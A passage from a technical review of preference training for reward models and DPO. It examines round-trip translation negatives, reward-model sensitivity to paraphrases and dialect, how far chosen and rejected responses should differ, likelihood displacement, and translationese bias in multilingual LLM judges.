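These results suggest that round-trip training carries a different risk for each kind of scorer. A DPO model might learn to avoid the words that one translator favors but learn little about natural writing in general, while an explicit reward model might learn something broader and apply it to other text that sounds translated. Testing this would require training both kinds of scorer on the same round-trip pairs.

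### Reward models also react to harmless edits

Most developers want a reward model to give similar scores to two texts that say the same thing. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering RewardBench's prompts and responses in 28 ways and measuring how often reward models still picked the right response.

For one alteration, round-trip translation, the researchers translated English text into Spanish and back five times with OPUS-MT, an open translation system. They repeated the process if a similarity score between the original and the result was below 0.7. They treat the result as a paraphrase but acknowledge that it may not preserve the meaning perfectly.

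Seven of the ten scorers tested lost 5 to 15 percentage points. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 90% to 75%, and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger LLM judge, fell from 92% to 79%.

Some of these losses probably come from translation errors that changed the meaning, since ten translations leave many chances for mistakes. But paraphrasing just once with Llama 3 70B hurt the smaller Skywork model about as much, lowering its score from 91% to 75%, so translation errors are unlikely to explain all of the losses.

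Both responses in a pair went through the translator, as in Razin and colleagues' test. In another alteration, to Python code, Wu and colleagues marked the two responses differently. They added the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the incorrect one. They also tried adding "# bad" to both programs. Neither change affects what the code does.

| Scorer | No comments | "# bad" on both | "# bad" on the correct one, "# good" on the other |
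|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 93% | 22% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 99% | 42% |

The same comment on both responses cancels out, as a translation trace would, but opposite comments outweigh the quality of the code in most pairs. The comparison with translation traces isn't exact, because "good" and "bad" have plain meanings that might reasonably affect the score. The result still shows how far a surface feature that differs between the two responses can outweigh their content.

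RewardBench's mathematics pairs contain a feature even more like a translation trace. Every chosen solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every rejected one puts it under an "# Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from 95% to 73% for the small Skywork model and from 91% to 71% for a 27-billion-parameter one. InternLM2-20B's accuracy barely changed, going from 94% to 95%. Some reward models had evidently learned to favor the boxed format, but they didn't rely on it completely, since they still got most pairs right after the swap.

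Wu and colleagues want a reward model to give a text and its round-trip translation nearly the same score, and they propose training reward models to score paraphrases alike. Using round-trip translations as rejected responses trains the scorer to push those two scores apart. Both aims can be reasonable, but a single reward model can't fully satisfy them on the same texts.

### Penalties for people's own language

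A scorer that marks down unusual wording may also mark down people who write that way. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models were 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences for the African American Language texts. They often scored those texts below their mainstream counterparts, and they favored replies in mainstream English even when the user wrote in African American Language.

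The study doesn't show that these reward models learned the penalty from round-trip negatives, so this too is an analogy. Mire and colleagues used both human-written and machine-translated African American Language, and a reward model might score the machine-translated texts lower because of the translation rather than the dialect. The human-written texts help guard against that.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) also compared reward model scores for paired texts in standard and African American English, and found a less consistent pattern. Most models leaned towards one dialect overall, but every model preferred standard English on some topics and African American English on others.

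Training could also reverse which dialect a reward model favored. In one comparison of reward models from the research institute AI2, the average gap was 0.41 points in favor of standard English for the base version of Llama 8B, but 0.19 points in favor of African American English after instruction tuning.

*The Dialect Tax* also scored words and word fragments on their own. Those found only in the dialect texts scored an average of 0.55 points higher than those found only in the standard ones. A reward model can thus score a dialect's individual words highly and still give a low score to a whole text that uses them.

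Similarly, a scorer might not penalize translationese when given a list of stiff or foreign-sounding phrases, even if it marks down complete translated answers. To detect this penalty, a developer should compare whole responses on more than one topic.

### When the trace is the point

So far the trace has been a shortcut that predicts the label without affecting the quality of the response. But if the aim is natural writing, as it was for Guo and colleagues, translationese is a fault, and a scorer should have a negative b.

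This reply is sound as far as it goes, but the trace usually includes more than unnatural language. It can also include side effects such as a shorter text or changed quotation marks. Call the unnatural language u and the side effects v:

r = a × q + b_u × u + b_v × v

In the training pairs, u and v always appear together, so their weights get the same update at every step. If both weights start at zero, a total penalty of −4 is split into −2 for each. A natural answer that has the side effects therefore loses 2 points. Even if it is one unit better than its competitor, which adds 0.5 points, its chance of winning is σ(0.5 − 2) = 0.18.

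When round-trip translation works as intended, both responses contain the same facts, so the pair provides no information about how to weigh a stiff sentence against a false one. In the museum example, the scorer would score a response without the translator's wording higher even if its quality were up to 8 units lower. No one chose that limit, which depends on when training stopped and how easily the scorer could detect the trace.

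Flawed negatives matter much less in a short round of DPO to adjust a model's style than in training a reward model that will also judge medical advice, code and arithmetic.

Guo and colleagues' results give the reply some support. Their models' grammar on test prompts moved closer to native Chinese, which would be unlikely if the models had learned only the translator's side effects. This is only a partial test, because the native Chinese in the chosen responses may account for some of that gain.

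A sharper test would separate the features that appeared together in training. Llama's own Chinese has English habits but was not translated, so it contains u without most of v. Native Chinese with shortened sentences and altered punctuation contains v without u. A scorer that had learned naturalness would give Llama's Chinese lower scores and largely ignore the changes to the native text. Pairing a stiff but correct answer with a fluent but false one would then show how strongly the scorer favors natural wording over accuracy.

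## How far apart the two responses should be

A rejected response can be far from the chosen one in quality, in wording or in both. In the museum answer, changing one letter of the code, from MAY10 to MAI10, makes it useless. An equally good answer by another writer might share hardly any words with the original. Researchers disagree about how large the quality gap should be. Small differences in wording cause a separate problem, especially for DPO.

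### The case for improving the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve and that making the rejected ones worse soon stops helping. They start by working out what perfect training would produce. Let p_c(y) be the share of chosen responses to a prompt that are y, and p_r(y) the same share for rejected responses. If the two responses in a pair are independent of each other, the ideal model is

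π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × ( p_c(y) / p_r(y) )^(1/β)

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to one. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, p_r and π_ref cancel, and the trained model simply reproduces the chosen responses.

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 25%, and β is 1.

| | Excellent | Ordinary | Poor | Gibberish |
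|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Rejected responses, mostly poor | 10% | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Resulting model | 82% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Rejected responses, half gibberish | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Resulting model | 82% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Rejected responses, nearly all gibberish | 1% | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Resulting model | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing poor answers with gibberish changes nothing, because neither is ever the chosen response. But if gibberish also replaces ordinary rejected answers, the model no longer learns that excellent answers are better than ordinary ones.

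Pan and colleagues tested the argument on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet been trained on preference data. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained the model on different pairings. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares chatbot answers. Before this training, the model scored 12.7%.

| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate |
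|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected one from high to worst added 2.9. In another comparison, with the chosen responses held fixed, widening the average reward gap from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate by only 0.8 points.

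They also studied a version of DPO in which the current model keeps writing new rejected responses. When β is small, this is almost the same as fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. Some of the model's own samples are more likely than average and some are less likely, so the pushes against them cancel out on average. On UltraFeedback, this version of DPO scored 37.6% and ordinary fine-tuning 35.8%. Because those scores are close, it matters more that Guo and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on the native Chinese alone.

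The formula fits round-trip pairs only loosely, however, because it assumes independent responses and a round-trip translation is made from the chosen response.

### Learning from two weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) place more emphasis on the difference between the two responses. They propose that a model can learn from a pair even when it can already write a better response than the chosen one.

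In a small experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the number to 4.4, as the model imitated those answers. DPO with three-heading answers as chosen and two-heading answers as rejected raised it to 81.1. The model had learned to favor more headings, and it turned nearly every word into one.

A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so a preference for three headings over two can carry over to answers with 80. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if that response never appears in the data, but their theorem doesn't rule out this effect because it treats every response separately. The effect helps when the developer wants more of something, but it is a risk when the goal is a particular style, because a pair of native and translated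 texts indicates the direction of the change but not how far it should go.

Geng and colleagues then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs of responses from small models, always labeling the larger model's response as preferred. They compared the results with those from Tülu 3's own preference data, which uses responses from much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels. Scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

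| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's dataset | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

The same study included training runs on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the student model's own, and added little after that.

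Both teams found that worsening the rejected response eventually stops helping, but they disagree about how much improving the chosen one helps. They started from the same model, so the starting point can't explain the disagreement, but their tests may. Pan and colleagues saw the largest effect in judged chat answers. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, going from low-quality to the best chosen responses added only 1.1 points. Geng and colleagues averaged over benchmarks that mostly test knowledge, reasoning and code.

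Developers have adopted the idea. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model family, describes "high-contrast" pairs for training its reasoning model. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), these pair reasoning by Qwen3-32B with reasoning by the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The Olmo 3 developers found that reinforcement learning produced larger gains after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. When Instella's developers first ran DPO on the same data, their model's accuracy fell. They got better results after switching off a mechanism that spreads work across the parts of the model. A conventional model hadn't needed this change, so the pairs were probably not at fault.

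Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got much worse results from pairing two models. They took a preference dataset with responses from many models and labels from an LLM judge, and replaced the responses with ones from one larger and one smaller model. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points on average when trained on the original dataset and lost 0.1 when trained on the replacements. They attribute the difference to shortcuts such as length. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs.

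The original dataset also had different responses and a judge, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcuts. A better test used responses from nine models, still without a judge. Average gains rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2-1.5B, but shrank slightly for Mistral-7B. Mixing sources seems to help, though not always. Round-trip data from one translator has the same weakness as data from one pair of models, and its smaller quality gap does less to offset it.

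### Why the worst of many samples is a poor choice

A developer who samples many answers to a prompt can choose how bad the rejected one is. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 answers per prompt and scored them with a reward model. They then trained four models on pairs from seven points in the range of scores.

The rejected response that worked best usually scored about two standard deviations below average, which is roughly the fifth-worst of 200 if the scores follow a normal distribution. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing that response with one scoring two standard deviations above average gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Too small a gap lowered the win rate much more, to 34.6% when the rejected response scored one standard deviation above average.

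Pairing the best answer with the worst produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The lowest-scoring of 200 answers may also be a broken one that the model almost never writes.

They recommend using the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all the samples as the chosen one. With 400 samples, this gave a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when the rejected response was the worst of all 400. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below average, but under a normal distribution it averages only 1.2 below. The useful range for the rejected response may therefore be fairly wide.

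Pan and colleagues' results also fit this better than they first seem to. Their "worst" response was the worst of only five, so they didn't test the extreme cases that hurt Xiao and colleagues' models.

### When the two texts share most of their words

Round-trip pairs can be close in both wording and quality, and DPO can then make the chosen response less likely as well as the rejected one. For example, suppose each word is one token and the pair is a fragment of the museum answer, where the chosen text is "You can't buy tickets" and the rejected text is "You cannot buy tickets".

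A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. "You" has the same probability in both texts, so it cancels. At the second token, DPO raises the probability of "can't" and lowers that of "cannot". The last two words are the same in both texts, but their probabilities don't necessarily cancel because they follow different words.

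Suppose the model gives "buy" a probability of 0.7 after "You can't" and 0.3 after the more formal "You cannot", where it might expect "purchase". Suppose also that one parameter raises or lowers "buy" after both phrases. The chosen text pushes this parameter up in proportion to 1 − 0.7, and the rejected text pushes it down in proportion to 1 − 0.3. The net push is

(1 − 0.7) − (1 − 0.3) = −0.4

so DPO makes "buy" less likely after both phrases. The table shows the effect of one large training step, using the same probabilities for "tickets".

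| Token | Chosen, before | Chosen, after | Rejected, before | Rejected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| can't / cannot | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| buy | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| tickets | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Whole text | 0.221 | 0.179 | 0.0045 | 0.0010 |

The chosen text is now less likely, but the rejected text's probability has fallen by a much larger proportion, so with β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.630. The lost probability goes to other texts, whose total share rises from 77.5% to 82.0%, and nothing in the pair determines which of them gain.

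This outcome isn't inevitable. If "buy" were equally likely after both phrases, the two pushes would cancel, and if it were more likely after "You cannot", DPO would raise it in both places. A real model also has parameters that affect only one of the phrases. More generally, if g_c and g_r are the gradients of the two texts' log-probabilities, a small DPO step changes the chosen text's log-probability in proportion to

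‖g_c‖² − ⟨g_c, g_r⟩

In the example this is 0.19 − 0.33 = −0.14. The chosen text loses probability when the two gradients overlap too much, which is more likely when the texts share most of their words.

DPO-Positive, a 2024 variant, addresses this by adding a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In the example, the penalty would be proportional to log(0.221 / 0.179), or 0.21. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues called the wider effect likelihood displacement. They showed that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely, so the lost probability can go to an answer with the opposite meaning.

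Geng and colleagues may have seen the same effect. Only two of their 21 Qwen pairings made Tülu worse, and both used chosen responses from the 72B model and rejected responses from either the 32B or the 14B model. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this was especially harmful because even the rejected responses were much better than Tülu's own, so DPO was suppressing good behavior.

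Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2026, including Gradient-Gated DPO and AdaDPO. A developer can also choose different rejected responses, as Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, using correct GPT-4o solutions as chosen responses and programs that failed at least one test as rejected ones. Failed programs from smaller models worked better than those each model had written itself before this training. For the 14B model, switching to failures from a 1B Llama model raised the success rate from 59.7% to 63.3%.

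Cai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task to find the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number is clearly wrong. One that returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, fails only when every number is negative. This second program shares most of its logic with the correct solution, so rejecting it gives the student less to learn from.

Another of their experiments nearly separates the effect of distance from that of quality. For each prompt, they took several failed programs from the same model and selected either those the 14B student was more likely to write or those it was less likely to write. They kept only prompts where the selected programs passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. When a 1.5B model wrote the programs, the less likely ones gave a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for the more likely ones.

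The difference is small, and likelihood is not the same as shared wording. Changes in the two responses' probabilities during training also didn't explain why smaller models' failures worked better, so this isn't evidence that likelihood displacement was the cause. Pan and colleagues found the opposite advantage in chat, where making 10% of their data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%.

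### Over-rejection in translation models

*X-ALMA*, which describes a translation model for 50 languages, provides evidence from pairs that resemble round trips. The developers mostly used human translations as chosen responses and the model's own as rejected ones. For well-resourced languages, they added pairs in which GPT-4o had revised the model's translation, and the two versions often differed by only a few words.

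Preference training pushed the model away from the style of the chosen translations as well, an effect the developers call over-rejection. The table gives results for Estonian, Finnish, Japanese, Georgian, Korean and Chinese. BLEU, here on a scale of 0 to 100, measures word overlap with a human translation, while COMET-22 is a learned metric that depends more on meaning.

| Training | BLEU, from English | COMET-22, from English | BLEU, into English |
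|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.5 | 90.1 | 32.1 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 53.6 | 7.1 |
| DPO with an imitation term | 23.5 | 90.2 | 27.8 |
| CPO | 22.2 | 90.2 | 26.5 |
| ARPO | 27.8 | 90.6 | 32.2 |

Plain DPO made the model collapse, which was prevented by adding an imitation term, −log π(y_c|x), that trains the model to reproduce the chosen translation. The COMET-22 score recovered, but BLEU stayed lower than before preference training. The model still translated accurately, but its wording was further from the human translations. This change in wording may be acceptable in a translation model, but it would defeat the purpose of using round-trip pairs to teach native style.

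CPO, an earlier method, includes the imitation term and drops DPO's reference model. The X-ALMA developers' remedy, adaptive-rejection preference optimization (ARPO), adds a weight τ to CPO's penalty on the rejected response:

loss = −log σ( β log π(y_c|x) − τ β log π(y_r|x) ) − log π(y_c|x)

τ = min( e^(1.5z) − 1, 1 )

Here z is the difference between the two texts' average log-probabilities per token. When z is 0.1, τ is 0.16, which greatly weakens the penalty. When z is 0.46 or more, τ is 1 and the penalty applies in full. Since ARPO differs from CPO only in this weight, the rise in BLEU from 22.2 to 27.8 is good evidence that penalizing similar translations too strongly caused much of the drift.

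But z compares probabilities instead of words. In the ticket example, the averages are −0.38 and −1.35, so τ is 1 even though three of the four words match, and only the imitation term would protect the chosen text. ARPO might therefore help little with a round trip that introduces a few very unlikely words. Conversely, two completely different answers with the same average probability would get a weight of zero.

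### Reward models and DPO can need different negatives

Pan, Geng, Xiao and their colleagues all measured what DPO does to a language model. Their advice may not carry over to a separate reward model, which uses rejected responses differently.

During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score every response that the model being trained writes. Some will be strange, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. A reward model trained only to compare native text with careful translations might give a high score to an answer that repeats one sentence 20 times. Its training data should therefore include some obviously terrible responses, as well as close pairs that teach it to rank good answers.

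DPO gains much less from terrible responses, because it changes the probabilities of the text and the model would hardly ever write gibberish anyway. With β = 0.1, lowering the log-probability of a gibberish response by 40 creates a reward gap of 4 and reduces the loss to 0.018. The pair then has almost no further effect on training, even though users would see no change in the model's responses. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, gibberish helped the 14B, 32B and 72B students little more than training longer on the chosen responses did. Real failed programs worked better as rejected responses, even when the team paired them with unrelated prompts.

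Near-copies carry the opposite risk. DPO trains the language model directly, so pushing against the rejected text can immediately lower the probability of the words it shares with the chosen one. When a reward model lowers the score of "You cannot buy tickets", it doesn't directly make any text less likely. The language model changes only later, when reinforcement learning uses the scores to judge its own responses.

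Both kinds of scorer still learn from the same contrast. Under Pan and colleagues' assumptions, the ideal score for a response is log(p_c(y) / p_r(y)), apart from a constant for each prompt. With round-trip pairs, this score measures how much more likely the text is to be an original than a translation.

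## Machine-translated training data and the scorers built on it

Developers who need a scorer for Swedish or Hindi often translate an entire English preference dataset, both chosen and rejected responses. If the translation trace is equally strong in both, it cancels out, so the weight b in the two-weight scorer stays at its initial value and the scorer does not learn to penalize translationese. But its training data contains no native writing, and translation can damage the pairs in other ways.

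### What translation removes from a dataset

Okapi was an early attempt, in 2023, to bring RLHF to many languages. Dang and colleagues blamed its weak results partly on poor translations, but they compared it with newer models that improved on it in many ways at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation quality.

The losses are easier to see in single sentences. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) collects 600 subtitle lines that the translation system OPUS-MT had turned into unnatural or wrong Swedish. A native speaker wrote a better version of each.

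| English line | OPUS-MT's Swedish | What went wrong | Human version |
|---|---|---|---|
| This dope watch | Den här knarkklockan | Means "this drug watch" | Den här fräna klockan |
| It's got good bones (about a house) | Den har bra ben | The idiom has no such meaning in Swedish | Den har bra stomme |
| Poor little thing | Stackars lilla sak | "Sak" is a word for objects, not people | Din stackare |
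| We all miss you | Vi saknar dig alla | Ungrammatical; "all" attaches to "you" | Vi alla saknar dig |

Translation also narrowed the vocabulary. The ratio of different words to total words was 33.0% in OPUS-MT's version and 35.0% in the human version. GPT-5 reached 34.8% on the same lines, so a modern language model loses much less variety. The annotators chose lines that OPUS-MT had handled badly, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary text.

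Translation can also remove the difference that made one response better than the other. Suppose an English prompt asks for a kind way to send a tired friend to bed. The chosen response is "Why don't you go get some sleep?" and the rejected one is "Go to bed." OPUS-MT translated the first as "Gå och lägg dig", which is also a normal translation of the second. The two Swedish responses could then be identical, and the scorer would learn nothing from the pair.

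Translation also doesn't change what a prompt is about. If a Swedish scorer is trained on translated American prompts, its data may include many questions about American tax forms and none about Swedish ones. Some useful prompts, such as a question about two Korean words that sound alike, can't be produced by translating English prompts.

### Testing scorers on translated pairs

Translation also affects tests of scorers. M-RewardBench, which Gureja and colleagues published in 2025, contains RewardBench's comparisons in 23 languages, with translations that experts checked. Scorers were more accurate on it when the translations were better. Low accuracy in a language can therefore reflect poorly translated test pairs as well as a weak scorer.

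Accuracy on M-RewardBench varies most across languages for small models. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen2.5-3B was right on 74.2% of the Chinese pairs and 60.5% of the Greek ones. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged only from 82.0% in Persian to 88.0% in Spanish.

They also tested the models on MM-Eval, which relies more on text by native speakers and includes questions about features of particular languages, such as homophones. A 49-billion-parameter multilingual reward model from the Nemotron family scored 88.8% on M-RewardBench and 76.3% on MM-Eval. The kind of task, rather than the native text, explains much of this drop, since the model scored 91.5% on MM-Eval's chat questions and 38.3% on its reasoning questions.

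### How translationese passes from data to model

Translation models learn by imitating reference translations, so they can pick up translationese directly from their training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Literalism*, asked three expert translators to mark unnatural passages in a sample of references from the training data of ALMA, an open family of translation models. In 40.4% of the English-to-Chinese references and 34.2% of the German-to-English ones, the translators marked more than a fifth of the text.

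These references came from standard translation benchmarks, so the problem isn't limited to cheap data. When translating a German sentence about guitar amplifiers, a model trained on the ordinary references wrote that the amplifiers "wait with an authenticity". The verb phrase "warten mit ... auf" means "offer", but "warten" alone means "wait".

Li and colleagues then tried to remove the translationese before training. They had GPT-4 polish the existing references and, for comparison, translate the same source sentences afresh. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version of the data, which held about 31,600 sentence pairs, with a tenth set aside for development. The expert translators ranked the three models from 1 (most natural) to 3.

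| Training references | Average rank, English to Chinese | Average rank, German to English | Quality score, English to Chinese | Quality score, German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | 2.3 | 80.0 | 80.5 |
| New translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 81.5 | 81.2 |
| Originals polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 81.8 | 81.0 |

The quality score comes from COMET-QE, a learned metric that compares a translation with its source. Polishing made the output clearly more natural without lowering this score. New translations by the same model helped much less, so a developer can't rely on a stronger translator to solve the problem.

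Asking GPT-4 for a natural style in the translation prompt didn't reliably make its translations more natural, but asking it to polish its finished translation reduced the share of markedly unnatural documents from 43% to 25% in one comparison. Li and colleagues conclude that language models can write naturally but learn to be literal when the task is called translation.

Training on the polished data also worked better than training on the original references and then having GPT-4 polish the model's output. The team measured this by perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable. That measure is slightly circular here, because a language model's edits tend to make text more predictable to other language models. The human rankings avoid this problem, but they cover only the three models in the table.

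These findings all concern models that generate text. They don't carry over directly to a reward model trained on translated pairs, because it doesn't learn to imitate either response. They do apply to the underlying language model if developers fine-tuned it on translated answers before adding the scoring layer.

### Keeping translated answers out of training

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and let a Norwegian model learn only from its own answers. They started with NorMistral 11B, a version of the open Mistral Nemo model trained further on Norwegian text, and first tuned it for one pass on 1,000 English conversations to teach it the chat format.

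Next came reinforcement learning on No Robots, an English collection of prompts and answers. The team translated the prompts into Norwegian and had the model write eight answers to each. An LLM judge scored the answers with the original English answer as a guide. The training signal for each answer was

A = (r − mean of the eight scores) / standard deviation of the eight scores

If two answers score 8 and six score 4, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.85. The two good answers get a signal of about 1.6 and the other six get about −0.5, so training makes the good answers more likely and the others less likely.

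The subtraction is why the judge doesn't have to write well in Norwegian. All eight answers come from the same fluent model. If the judge favors translationese but the answers contain almost none, that bias affects all eight scores equally, and subtracting the mean removes it.

For the main experiment, Samuel and colleagues deliberately used a judge with poor Norwegian, the standard chat version of Mistral Nemo. They compared three models:

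- the one trained by reinforcement learning on its own answers
- a NorMistral model fine-tuned on No Robots answers that a 72-billion-parameter translation model had put into Norwegian
- Mistral Nemo itself, as an example of ordinary multilingual fine-tuning

Five native speakers compared 300 pairs of the models' answers to 100 prompts, judging only fluency. Each spent 15 to 20 hours on the task. The table gives the win rate of each row's model against each column's model, counting a tie as half a win.

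| Model | Against own answers | Against translated answers | Against Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own answers | – | 67.5% | 91.8% |
| Fine-tuned on translated answers | 32.5% | – | 87.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 8.2% | 12.5% | – |

The annotators found no difference in a third of the comparisons between the first two models, so the model trained on its own answers won about 51% outright and lost about 16%. That is a clear advantage, but both models wrote fluent Norwegian, and the one trained on translations lapsed only occasionally.

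Mistral Nemo's poor performance is weaker evidence about multilingual fine-tuning, because the model never had NorMistral's extra Norwegian training. That difference alone could account for most of the gap.

The first comparison changes two things, because one model learned by reinforcement and the other by imitation. A smaller experiment separates them better. The researchers kept the reinforcement learning and translated only the 1,000 warm-up conversations. Fluency on an automatic scale fell from 94.2% to 91.0%. Four passes over the English conversations, instead of one, lowered it only to 92.8%, so translating the conversations reduced fluency more than repeating them in English did.

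Better translators lowered the score less. The model fine-tuned on translated answers scored 85.7% with the largest translator, 75.5% with the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB, and 68.2% with a small OPUS model. The model trained on its own answers scored 92.2%, well above the result with any of the five translators tested.

Across eight judges, a judge's own fluency was almost uncorrelated (0.067) with the fluency of the model trained using that judge. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 39.0% for its own Norwegian, but the model trained with it as the judge scored 93.1%.

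This depends on having a model that already writes the language well. NorMistral was trained on a great deal of native Norwegian. Where no such model exists, all eight answers may contain translationese, and subtracting the mean won't remove it.

### Do judges favor translated text?

A judge's preferences matter more when it compares native text with translated text. Zhang and colleagues built a test for this from BELEBELE, a set of reading passages and questions in 122 language variants. They used 200 items in each of 30 languages, ten high-resource, ten medium-resource and ten low-resource. For each item, a judge compared the human text with a version that NLLB had translated into another language and back. The two versions differed in length by no more than 5%.

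Judges sometimes favor whichever answer comes first, so each pair went to the judge in both orders. The main measure, bias severity, uses only the pairs on which the two verdicts agree:

severity = consistent verdicts for the machine version / all consistent verdicts

If a judge gives consistent verdicts on 160 of 200 pairs and picks the machine version in 40 of those 160, the severity is 0.25. GPT-4o showed little bias in well-resourced languages and much more in poorly resourced ones.

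Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that models learn mostly from English and process other languages in a partly English way, so a text may seem better to a model if its internal representation resembles that of English. The other is that judges may favor text that is easy to predict from its English translation. The researchers could calculate a proxy for each.

For resemblance to English, they compare a text's internal state at every layer of the model with the average state for English text. The average cosine similarity is the text's alignment score, and the proxy for a pair is

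CAD = alignment of the human text − alignment of the machine text

A negative value means that the machine text is more English-like. For predictability, they give the model the English translation and measure how surprising it finds each token of the text, on average:

SSR = surprise at the machine text / surprise at the human text

If the averages are 1.5 and 2.0, the ratio is 0.75, and the machine text is more predictable. In the main analysis, judges chose the machine version more often when CAD was low. The machine versions they chose also had lower ratios.

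These are correlations, and the evidence for the first is inconsistent. In an appendix, ordinary judges chose the machine version more often when CAD was high, the reverse of the main result. The appendix also describes CAD as the structural difference between a translation and its source, so the name may refer to two different measures.

The second correlation may simply reflect text quality. Some round-trip translations come back garbled. Clean ones are easier to predict from the English, and they also deserve to win more often. Judges could therefore prefer predictable texts without using predictability as a shortcut.

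### When guessing looks like bias

A judge that can't read a language at all would pick the machine translation in about half of its consistent verdicts, for a severity of 0.5. Every severity in the paper's tables is below that, so on average even the most biased judges chose the human text more often than the translation. "Favoring translated text" is therefore too strong a description, unless the judge would otherwise have done much better.

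This makes the pattern across languages hard to interpret. Suppose a judge picks the human text whenever it understands the pair and guesses otherwise. If half of its consistent verdicts are guesses, its severity is 0.25. The untuned judge's average severity for low-resource languages on Aya, the instruction dataset with answers from native speakers, was 0.272. Under this assumption, guessing in 54% of its consistent verdicts would produce that average without any bias toward translations. The correlations with the two proxies count against pure guessing, but they don't show how much of the severity comes from bias.

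The detailed results come from a version of the test with factual errors, which complicates them further. The researchers describe inserting a small error into the machine text, so that a good judge should always choose the human one. But in two of their three printed examples, the faulty answer is the human text with an error inserted. One example asks about the nutritional value of oil. The correct answer advises people not to eat too much fat, and the faulty answer repeats it word for word until the end, where it encourages people to eat more. A judge that picks the faulty answer has missed a factual error, which has nothing to do with translationese. If many items follow this pattern, part of the measured severity reflects poor reading comprehension.

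Some of the human text is also translated. Human translators produced BELEBELE's other language versions from English, so a judge is often comparing a person's translation with a machine's retranslation of it. Zhang and colleagues say that their references may include high-quality translations.

The pattern by language resources also appears on Aya and on XL-Sum, a set of news summaries, so that weakness doesn't explain it away. The table gives average severities in the version with errors for an untuned Qwen3 judge, the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, and DIBJudge, the paper's own method.

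| Dataset | Language resources | Untuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | DIBJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BELEBELE | High | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| BELEBELE | Medium | 0.091 | 0.085 | 0.013 |
| BELEBELE | Low | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.097 |
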